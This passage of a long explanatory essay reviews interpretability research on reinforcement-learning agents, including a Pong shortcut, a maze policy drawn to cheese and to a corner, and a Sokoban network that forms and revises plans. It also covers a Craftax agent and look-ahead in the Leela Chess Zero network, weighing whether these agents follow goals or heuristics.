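The Pong agent may want to return the ball but judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. It would then play well in ordinary games and badly when the paddle was hidden or stationary, as the experiments found. Like Bennett's animal that snaps at a piece of bark, it would have a goal and a false belief, in this case about where the ball is.

Some evidence suggests that the ball's poor visibility contributes to the problem. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) wrote their own version of Pong and noticed signs of the same shortcut three years before the decision tree revealed it. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won 21 points, but they did no better than random play against a person or an opponent that tracked the ball only when it was approaching. When Neuwirth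 and Riley widened the ball from 2 pixels to 6 and changed no other settings, the resulting agent could compete against a person.

Blüml and colleagues found something similar with PPO agents that received images with the background masked out. These agents scored 18 in ordinary Pong and still scored 12 against the lazy opponent. They had trained for only 40 million frames, so the comparison with standard PPO is imperfect. Enlarging the ball and masking the background both made the ball easier to pick out, without changing what earned points.

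However, these comparisons are between different agents. They suggest that the ball's visibility affects which cue a policy learns to use, but not that an agent that follows the paddle has any further goal. Training might have produced the rule "stay level with the opponent's paddle" when the ball was hard to see, and "stay level with the ball" when it was easy to see. We also can't infer from a high score that an agent has an accurate internal picture of the ball. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that learn a world model, an internal simulation of the game, and use it to train their policies. The agents played well even though their world models were poor.

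For now, the rule explains the Pong agents that collapsed better than the goal does. It predicted their failures directly, whereas the goal predicts them only if we also assume the agents believe the ball is wherever the opponent's paddle is, which would need separate evidence.

The easiest test would be to stop the opponent's paddle, make the ball large and steady so that it is easy to see, and check whether the agent starts to follow the ball without further training. If it did, that would support the goal explanation, but we would learn less if it didn't, because the network may never have learned to locate the ball. A person would start watching the ball after a few misses, but a policy that receives only the last four frames has no record of earlier misses.

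Distinguishing a false belief from a missing goal therefore requires looking inside the network. The experimenter would first train a probe to read the network's estimate of the ball's height, using frames in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights so that the probe can tell them apart. The experimenter would then change this estimate while keeping the image the same. If the agent's paddle did not respond, the estimate would probably not be guiding it, and the false-belief explanation would lose its main support.

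Even if the paddle did respond, the agent might only be following the rule "stay level with where the ball seems to be". To rule this out, the experimenter could make the same edit just before the ball bounces off the top or bottom wall, when returning it may require moving away from the ball's current height. An agent that aims to return the ball should move to where the ball, as the network now represents it, will arrive, and should do so at many speeds and angles, including when the opponent's paddle is elsewhere.

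## A maze-solving network drawn to cheese and to a corner

In 2023 researchers made this kind of edit to a maze-solving network. They changed where the network represented a piece of cheese, and the agent often walked to the new place. The agent is harder to classify than the Pong players, though, because it heads for the cheese in some mazes and for an empty corner in others.

Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, had trained the network. In their game, a mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. Mazes are up to 25 by 25 squares. During training the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region, but in tests it could be anywhere. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by applying the same small filters at every position. It receives a picture of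 the whole maze at each step and has no memory of earlier steps.

Always going to the corner would not have earned full reward in training, because the cheese could be on any open square in the region. The trained agent reached the cheese in almost every episode, so the network must have learned to respond to the cheese itself, at least near the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what the network does elsewhere and which parts of it produce that behaviour.

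### Predicting which way the mouse turns

These mazes have no loops, so exactly one path connects any two squares. The mouse's paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same, then split at what the team calls the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square.

Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, two members of the team, analysed these choices in the post *Behavioral statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that posed a real choice. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was right 82.4 per cent of the time using only three distances.

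| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All the coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances is greater. Grietzer and Turner do not state the units. If they had measured in squares, cheese ten squares from the corner would almost never attract the mouse, which is not what happened. They had presumably standardised the distances, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. With a, b and c for the three distances in the order of the table, the regression then gives

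log-odds of getting the cheese = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

In a maze where all three distances are average, the log-odds are 1.355, which is a probability of 79 per cent. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther than average from the corner, the probability falls to 49 per cent. If it is also one standard deviation farther from the decision square on both measures, the probability falls to 24 per cent.

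These coefficients are less certain than they look, because the two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When two measurements rise and fall together, a regression has trouble separating their effects, a problem called collinearity. It is usually measured by the variance inflation factor, which for two variables is 1/(1 − r²). Here the factor is about 4.65, so the uncertainty in each coefficient is a little over twice what it would be if the distances were uncorrelated. Statisticians often treat values above 4 as a warning. Dropping either distance lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 of a percentage point, because the other carries much of the same information, but dropping both lowers it by about 5 points.

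Collinearity can reverse a coefficient's sign. Grietzer and Turner therefore started with six distances that were each predictive on their own, ran the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and kept the three whose coefficients kept the same sign throughout.

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has the weakest support. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to thirteen networks, including this one, trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The coefficient for this distance was zero in three of them and positive in one, while the other two distances had negative coefficients in all thirteen.

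The team also edited mazes by hand and found that lengthening the path to the cheese, while keeping the straight-line distances the same, reliably made a first move towards the cheese less likely. Looking at the first move is useful because the regression predicted whether the mouse ever got the cheese, and a longer path gives an agent that acts partly at random more chances to take a wrong turn. Mazes that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to construct and gave mixed results. The paper nevertheless concludes that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the network's pursuit of it. Grietzer and Turner expressed low confidence in that effect in their post, which seems closer to the evidence.

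### What an agent with fixed goals would do

The doubtful distance matters because it could rule out a simple goal explanation. Suppose the agent assigns a fixed value C to the cheese and K to the corner, and discounts both by a factor γ for every step it must take. If the cheese is s steps from the decision square and the corner is t steps away, the agent should turn towards the cheese when

γˢC > γᵗK

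With γ at 0.9 and the corner worth twice as much as the cheese, the cheese would have to be at least seven steps nearer than the corner for the agent to choose it. Straight-line distance is not in the formula, so the agent should make the same choice whether the cheese is just behind a wall or far across the maze, provided the walks are equally long. If straight-line distance still affects the choice when the walks are equally long, the agent is responding to how close the cheese looks.

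The data also give some support to the discounting agent, though Grietzer and Turner set this evidence aside. When they added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner to their three distances, accuracy rose to 84.1 per cent and the new variable had a positive coefficient. They distrusted this result because the sign was negative when they used the variable alone, and because they saw no intuitive mechanism for it. But the walk from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so its length is s + t. The regression already included s, so a positive coefficient on s + t means the mouse favours the cheese more when the corner is farther away, as the formula predicts. Collinearity makes this coefficient unreliable too, but the change of sign is not enough to dismiss it.

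Discounting alone cannot explain why the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is the best predictor. Grietzer and Turner suggested a more elaborate utility function that might explain it. The agent receives some value every turn, with more value the closer it is to the corner, and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. It discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. If it knew, it would have a reason to avoid the cheese, because ending the game would cut off the value it gets from being near the corner. Such an agent loses little value by detouring to cheese near the corner, but a detour to cheese far from the corner means many turns in low-value squares. A long walk to the cheese also delays the bonus.

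This would account for both of the well-supported effects. Grietzer and Turner doubted that it would match the data in detail, but they had not checked. It predicts no separate effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Such an effect would count against it, but the effect disappeared in the second batch.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the picture. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and found eleven channels in which the high values followed it. In channel 55, for example, the values are around 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere.

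To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the values in the eleven channels with values from a run on another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, however different the walls are. In 200 mazes, the patch changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

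Moving the real cheese would often leave the mouse's preferred turn unchanged, so we should not expect the first figure to be near 100 per cent. But the second figure should have been near zero, so the channels probably also carry something besides the cheese's location.

A broader measure gave weaker results. Across every open square of 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese had been at a random location and 0.88 per cent when it had been in the same place. Patching eleven randomly chosen channels gave 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, so those channels showed no sensitivity to the cheese. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is smaller than they would expect if the original eleven channels only tracked cheese, but note that the average could reflect either many trivial changes or large changes at a few important squares.

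The researchers also edited the channels directly. When they set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. The layer has 32,768 activations, and they changed only this one.

The control was only partial. To measure it, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, chose a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the path there:

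P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. If the mouse made each correct move with probability 0.647, it would complete a ten-step path without a pause or a wrong turn only about 1.3 per cent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6 per cent of the time. These averages combine easy and hard targets, and the edits worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner.

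We would expect some of these failures even if the edit perfectly imitated moving the cheese, because the mouse often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner. But placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese that the team did not find.

### Shard theory

Turner interpreted the network through shard theory, which he and Quintin Pope had proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, if someone tells a joke and enjoys seeing a friend smile, the thoughts that led to the joke become more likely in similar situations. *Shard Theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to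 artificial networks. When a computation that steers behaviour leads to reward, training strengthens it and makes similar inputs more likely to trigger it.

In training, the mouse earned its reward by moving towards cheese that was close to the top-right corner and usually close to the mouse. Shard theory therefore predicts that cheese will attract the mouse most strongly in similar situations, and gradually less in situations that differ more from training. A separate attraction to the top-right corner competes with the attraction to cheese. Grietzer and Turner describe the network's decisions as coalitions of "heuristic submodules whose voting-power varies based on context".

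The regression broadly fits this account. Before the project began, Turner had also proposed looking for an effect of straight-line distance, because shard theory led him to expect one. A prediction made in advance usually counts for more than an explanation found afterwards, but straight-line distance had the weakest support of the distances.

Shard theory is also very flexible. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner and settles well below the top-right region. The team concluded that the network has more than two shards. That may be right, but anyone who can add a shard for every unexpected result can explain any behaviour. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which shards a given training process would produce and how strong each would be.

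One possible test is whether the agent's priorities change as it moves through a single maze. An agent with one fixed utility function should not set out for the cheese and then abandon it halfway for no new reason. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspected that this network was inconsistent in this way, but they noted that its choices at one decision square per maze cannot show whether it was.

### A belief about the cheese, or a desire for it?

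The team called the eleven channels part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their first report objected that the channels might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese ought to change the agent's beliefs but not its desires, and the activations in channel 55 do move with the cheese. Editing those activations might therefore change where the agent goes without changing what it wants, like telling a shopper that the bakery has moved.

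Turner replied that any motivation must ultimately be made of parts that are not motivations. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the whole chain of computation that draws the agent towards a place, normally the cheese's location, so a representation of where the cheese is can be part of the motivation. Grietzer added that different cheese channels seemed to feed different computations, each encouraging the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

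Turner's usage is coherent but does not answer the objection about the channels, which applies equally to the robot with the edited charger location. A separate experiment by Mini and colleagues supports the belief interpretation. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step in that maze. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

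The team first thought they might have turned down a general desire for cheese. In that case, adding the vector should have made the mouse keener, but it had almost no effect. The subtraction also carried over to another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, the mouse behaved just as it did when the cheese was absent. These results suggest that the subtraction mostly stopped the network from detecting cheese at one location. (Turner and others soon used similar vectors to steer language models.)

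The team made another vector in the same way, by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right reachable square was higher up. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the vector raises the priority of going there, which would make it more like a desire. But it could instead make the network register an open path to the far corner. Subtracting the vector also did not reduce the mouse's tendency to go to the corner.

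To separate desire from belief, an experimenter would need an edit that changes how readily the mouse seeks cheese without changing where it goes when it seeks cheese. The edit would also have to work wherever the cheese was. Neither the cheese vector nor the edits to the eleven channels meet this standard.

### Heuristics or context-dependent goals?

Grietzer and Turner's post described the network in terms of heuristic submodules, while the same team's paper says that it pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". Both descriptions fit the regression, since the cheese being near the corner could be the condition for triggering a heuristic or for pursuing a goal.

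There is a reasonable case for speaking of goals in the behavioural sense, because the mouse reaches the cheese through mazes it has never met, each requiring different turns. This comes closer to meeting Bennett's unity condition than staying level with an opponent's paddle does. But the mazes have no loops, so there is only one route to the cheese, and we cannot block it to see whether the mouse finds another. An experimenter could add loops, but a network that had never seen one might fail for lack of skill.

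*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up study of the same network, offers some evidence that the network uses heuristics. It found channels in the last convolutional layer that correspond to directions of movement. When the total activation of channel 73 was high at a decision square, the mouse moved right in 98 per cent of mazes. When the cheese was in its training region, moving right led to it in all of those mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, moving right led to it in only about a third of them and towards the corner in the rest.

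Channel 121 has the same role for moving up. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where moving up is seldom useful, setting the channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. The study's hypothesis is that many components each push the network toward a particular move, and the final layers add up these effects.

This is evidence that the channel affects what the mouse does, but weak evidence against a goal. Any agent, even one that plans, has to turn its decision into a movement such as "up" or "right" just before acting. Weakening the tendency to go up would also help many agents when the cheese is at the bottom. The study's more informative finding is that the channels reliably indicate the path to the cheese in familiar mazes and often the path to the corner in others. Finding out why would require tracing the computation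 further back.

### Would a more capable agent simply seek cheese?

Another objection is that the network was too weak for us to learn much from it about capable agents. A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post predicted that even a slightly better training process would produce a pure cheese-finder, and that as agents' performance improved, a single goal would predict their behaviour better than shards would.

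Turner answered that this network already reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and that a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer did too. Networks that trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region still went to the corner occasionally. He thought that networks with this architecture would struggle to carry out an explicit search for a path. (Other architectures may be better suited to planning, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a recurrent network plans in the puzzle game Sokoban.)

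Later work suggests that the commenter was right about changing the training but that capability was not the main issue. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in similar mazes with the cheese usually in the top-left corner, and varied the share of mazes in which it was elsewhere. With ordinary training, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the mazes. These agents navigated capably, so they had the skill to reach the cheese.

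Training on a few mazes that separate the cheese from the corner may not be enough to remove an agent's preference for the corner. If the greatest possible return in any maze is 1 and only 1 per cent of mazes separate the two, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the preference intact.

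Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with training based on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and what the agent actually gets. An algorithm looks for mazes where the regret is high and trains the agent on them more often. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it soon sees many more of those mazes. With this method, 1 per cent was enough for the agents to learn to seek the cheese. As the training improved, agents reached the cheese in more positions, so intermediate agents sought it in some places and not in others, like the network that Mini and colleagues studied.

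If an agent reaches the cheese wherever it is, "it seeks cheese" is a shorter and better prediction than a list of shards and the conditions that activate them. Turner could describe the same agent as having one cheese shard that is active everywhere, and he expected more varied cheese locations to produce something close to that. But both descriptions would predict the same behaviour. Shard theory is more useful for agents whose training left the cheese and the corner partly confounded.

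The follow-up study suggested that the corner may still attract the mouse because the mouse first learned to go there and only later learned to go to the cheese, without losing the earlier tendency. Brown and Young (2026) found something similar in other maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained copies of them to reach a different one. After the second stage, the copies were still attracted to features of the first object, even when those features no longer earned any reward.

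Brown and Young model each object's value as a sum of values for its features, and training as raising the total for the rewarded object to a fixed level. In a simplified version of their model, suppose the level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a black cross gives "black" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, that object already has a value of 2 because of its shape. Training only has to add another 2, which it splits equally, so "cross" rises to 3 and "red" reaches only 1. Without the first stage, "red" would have reached 2. The agent also keeps its attraction to black objects. (In their data the order of the stages mattered less than this example might suggest, since a version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.)

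They also tested whether the agents' preferences were consistent. They put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 mazes for each pair, and gave every object a single score for each agent. The probability of choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

The scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the pairs that Brown and Young had not used to fit them. An agent with a stable utility function would behave this way, and nothing in training required it, because the agents had earned reward for only one object at a time. But each prediction concerns an average over 100 random mazes, in which either object might be nearer. An agent could have stable average preferences and still switch between objects according to which looked closer. Testing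 for this would require keeping the pair of objects and the length of each path the same while varying only the straight-line distances.

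## A Sokoban player that forms plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers can block an agent's route and see whether it finds another, a test that the mouse's mazes did not allow. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plans a route for each box in advance and finds a new one when a wall blocks it. A short rule such as "push each box towards the nearest target" doesn't predict this behaviour.

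### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost.

The player in this experiment earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. Suppose a target lies at the mouth of a corridor with a box beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target earns 1 point immediately, but it blocks the corridor and prevents the player from earning the 10 points for finishing. The player should first push that box out of the way, which earns nothing at the time.

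Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Its memory consists of grids that match the layout of the board and carry over from one move to the next. Three layers update this memory three times before every move, and each round of updates is called a tick. The training was model-free, which means nobody gave the network a program for predicting how a move would change the board, or a procedure for searching through moves. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

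Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. One sign of planning they looked for was better play with more time to think. When they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success on harder levels rose by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

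This result doesn't rule out complex heuristics. The network's layers mostly pass information between neighbouring squares, so a distant wall may take several ticks to affect the choice of move. Extra ticks would therefore also help heuristics that pass information about obstacles across the board, even if the network never represented a sequence of future moves.

### Reading the routes

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

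To test the first condition, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The smallest probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. Baseline probes instead received the square's contents on the board.

Most squares never see a push, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Averaging their scores for the five possible answers gives these results for the network's second layer:

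| What the probe receives | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Network's memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network's memory, 3×3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because it is hard to predict where a box will go from the contents of a single square. The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison, but predictions from the network's memory are still much better. A simple probe can't solve a level by itself, so the high scores suggest that the network has already computed the routes.

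The plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stored such a list, for example "left, left, up", but probes that read a whole layer at once predicted the action a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than the baseline did.

### Extending and revising a plan

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick and watched the arrows appear. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning method that works from the start and the goal at the same time.

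Some routes changed before the agent had acted on them. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows for that route disappeared and arrows for a longer one appeared. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, then one was rerouted to a different target. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. They chose the examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often such revisions happen.

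They also changed the walls during play. In all five examples where they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed another route. Bennett's unity condition requires this flexibility. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three examples and stayed the same in two. An agent with the goal of solving the level as quickly as possible should have switched every time. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones.

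A larger test used levels like the one with the blocked corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the network solved at least half the levels without extra time. To solve at least half at length 6, it needed to stand still for one step first, rising to two steps at length 10 and three at length 14. Heuristics that spread warnings from square to square might also need more time for longer corridors, but the probes showed a planned path growing back from the far end of the corridor, and the plan for the nearer box changed when this path reached the entrance.

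The network also gains planning time without an experimenter's help. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that their version of the network sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they improved faster during the circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Making the network stand still for six steps before it moved eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. An observer who saw only the agent's movements might have attributed the circling to a faulty rule.

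### Making the network follow a different plan

The third condition requires an intervention. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same place. The network normally takes the short one. To change this, they edited its memory g at selected squares by adding the direction w that a probe had learned for a particular answer:

g′ = g + w

They added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size.

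| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random edits varied widely between directions, but the averages were always well below those for the real edits. The experimenters had supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the network filled in the rest.

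A second set of levels contained corridors that the network always blocked when it had no extra time. Bush and colleagues added a single arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor. When they made this edit in the second layer, the network usually pushed the nearby box out of the way and solved the level. The arrow showed only the agent's own path but also changed what the agent did with the box, as we would expect if the network checks parts of its plan against each other.

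Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on standard hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Many failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

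The same study found little sign that the network represents which target it will fill next. Probes could predict the next target to some extent, but edits based on them had the intended effect less than 5 per cent of the time. The network seems to choose a target by completing a route to it.

### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper by the same group, explains much of the mechanism. The network's memory has 96 channels, and 59 of them represent parts of a route. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so and others hold later moves, which lets the network plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions.

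To check that these channels matter, the researchers erased the information the channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent. It fell by about 10 per cent when they erased the other 37 channels instead, and by 41 per cent when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels.

Routes grow through kernels, the small filters in the network's convolutional layers. Let R(x) be the "box right" value at position x along a row, and D(x) the "box down" value at the same position. Leaving out many details, one update looks roughly like this:

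new R(x) = R(x) + a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) − c·D(x) − W(x)

The term with a extends a route forwards: if the agent will push a box right from square 3, the box will arrive at square 4 and may need another push. The term with b extends a route backwards from a target in the same way. W(x) is large at obstacles, which makes the value there negative. The terms with a and b then carry the negative value back along the route, erasing the route. Other kernels start routes at boxes and targets, and weaker ones allow a route to turn.

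The researchers tested the erasing step on a level where a route ran into a wall. When they forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route through the wall.

The term with c makes different directions compete at the same square. If two routes are equally good, a small advantage for one grows until the other disappears. When the researchers cut the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active. They also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points.

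It is less clear whether this amounts to search. Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, estimate the value of each and pick the best. They had looked for a representation of a plan's value and found none. The later work shows that competing routes coexist for a while and that the network drops those that hit obstacles. This counts as a modest form of evaluation, in which the network predicts whether a route is possible, but not as calculating how much reward each plan would bring.

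### Is a planner made of rules still following a rule?

Each kernel applies something like a local rule, such as "if the plan pushes a box right from here, extend the push to the next square unless there is a wall". Someone who favours rule explanations could say that the network still follows rules, only more of them than the Pong player does.

However, these rules describe the network's internal values rather than the agent's behaviour. To predict the agent's next move from the kernels, we would have to apply them across the whole board for many ticks, which means working out the plan ourselves. Any planner, including a hand-written one, consists of simple operations at some level, so finding local rules in the network isn't evidence against planning. No one has proposed a short behavioural rule that predicts the agent's moves as well as its plan does.

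The local rules predict some behaviour that a goal would not. The network normally takes short routes, and the kernels suggest this is because a short route usually connects first and then suppresses the alternatives. Since training penalised every step, we might otherwise suppose that the network has the goal of solving levels quickly.

An experiment distinguished between these explanations. The researchers loaded two partly finished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had the stronger activation when it arrived. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. This shows that the network doesn't compare the lengths of routes, but it is little evidence of how the network ordinarily performs, because it would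 never start a normal level with routes already in its memory.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The paper treats the path values as a learned value function that differs from the training reward because it ignores the cost of each step. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but calling the path values a value function is less justified, since they mark which pushes belong to a workable route and do not add up the rewards that would follow.

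The account of the mechanism also doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the plan.

### A crafting game where probes found no goals

A similar search found no evidence of internal goals in an agent trained to play Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Researchers trained an agent with about five million weights and used probes to look for the goals it might be pursuing at each moment. The probes were accurate, but no more so than probes given only the agent's observation. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

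The baseline did well in Craftax because the surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. In Sokoban the baseline did badly, so the network's memory could reveal more than the baseline did. The Craftax result therefore gives no evidence that the agent represents goals, but it isn't strong evidence that the agent has none. A better test would use situations where several goals are equally reasonable given what the agent can see.

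The researchers had more success with the agent's weights. They trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward for killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. The researchers thought the transplants had probably strengthened reflexes tied to particular tasks, because they saw no sign of long-term planning. If so, the agent resembles the one that shard theory describes.

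### Planning without a lasting goal

A system can plan without having a lasting goal of its own. A satellite navigation device calculates a route to any address and a new one after a wrong turn, but if the driver changes the destination, it does nothing to restore the old one.

In the behavioural sense, the Sokoban network has a goal, at least while it is playing a level. It abandons one route, finds another, and still gets the boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues also showed it boards with no player on them, where it could not affect anything, and it still formed routes from boxes to targets. On some of these boards the plan disappeared after many steps, and the researchers could not explain why.

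Whether the network represents this goal is less clear. Every level it trained on had the same objective, so it could learn to solve them without storing "put boxes on targets" separately from the machinery that connects the two. The successful edits changed the route, not the objective. Editing where the network represents a target would probably redirect its plans, but as with the cheese channels, this might change its belief about where the target is rather than its goal. Evidence of a separate goal would require an edit that made the same planning machinery work toward a different goal, such as clearing every box off the targets.

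Plans can also serve short-lived ends. Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. In preliminary results, probes found planned paths that often led to a pill, or to a ghost while the ghosts were edible. The network changed large parts of these plans as the game went on. The planned paths could reflect a single goal of scoring points, with pills and ghosts as means to it, or a different short-lived goal triggered by each situation.

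## A chess network that finds the winning move and does not play it

The Sokoban network generally follows the plans it forms, but the network inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, sometimes computes a winning line and then selects a safer move. Look-ahead and a tendency towards caution both influence its choice, so neither "it wants to win" nor a rule such as "avoid sacrifices" predicts its play well.

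Leela combines this network with a search program. The network takes a position and outputs a policy over the legal moves and a value estimate, which gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program uses both to explore possible continuations. Leela trains by playing against itself. Training shifts the policy towards the moves that the search explored most, and the value estimate towards the result of the game. Researchers usually study the network with the search program switched off, so any look-ahead they find must happen inside the network.

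### Future moves inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has only one winning first move. The third move, counting both players' moves, is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply.

The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store information about the third move at the square where the piece would land. They made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time.

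In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

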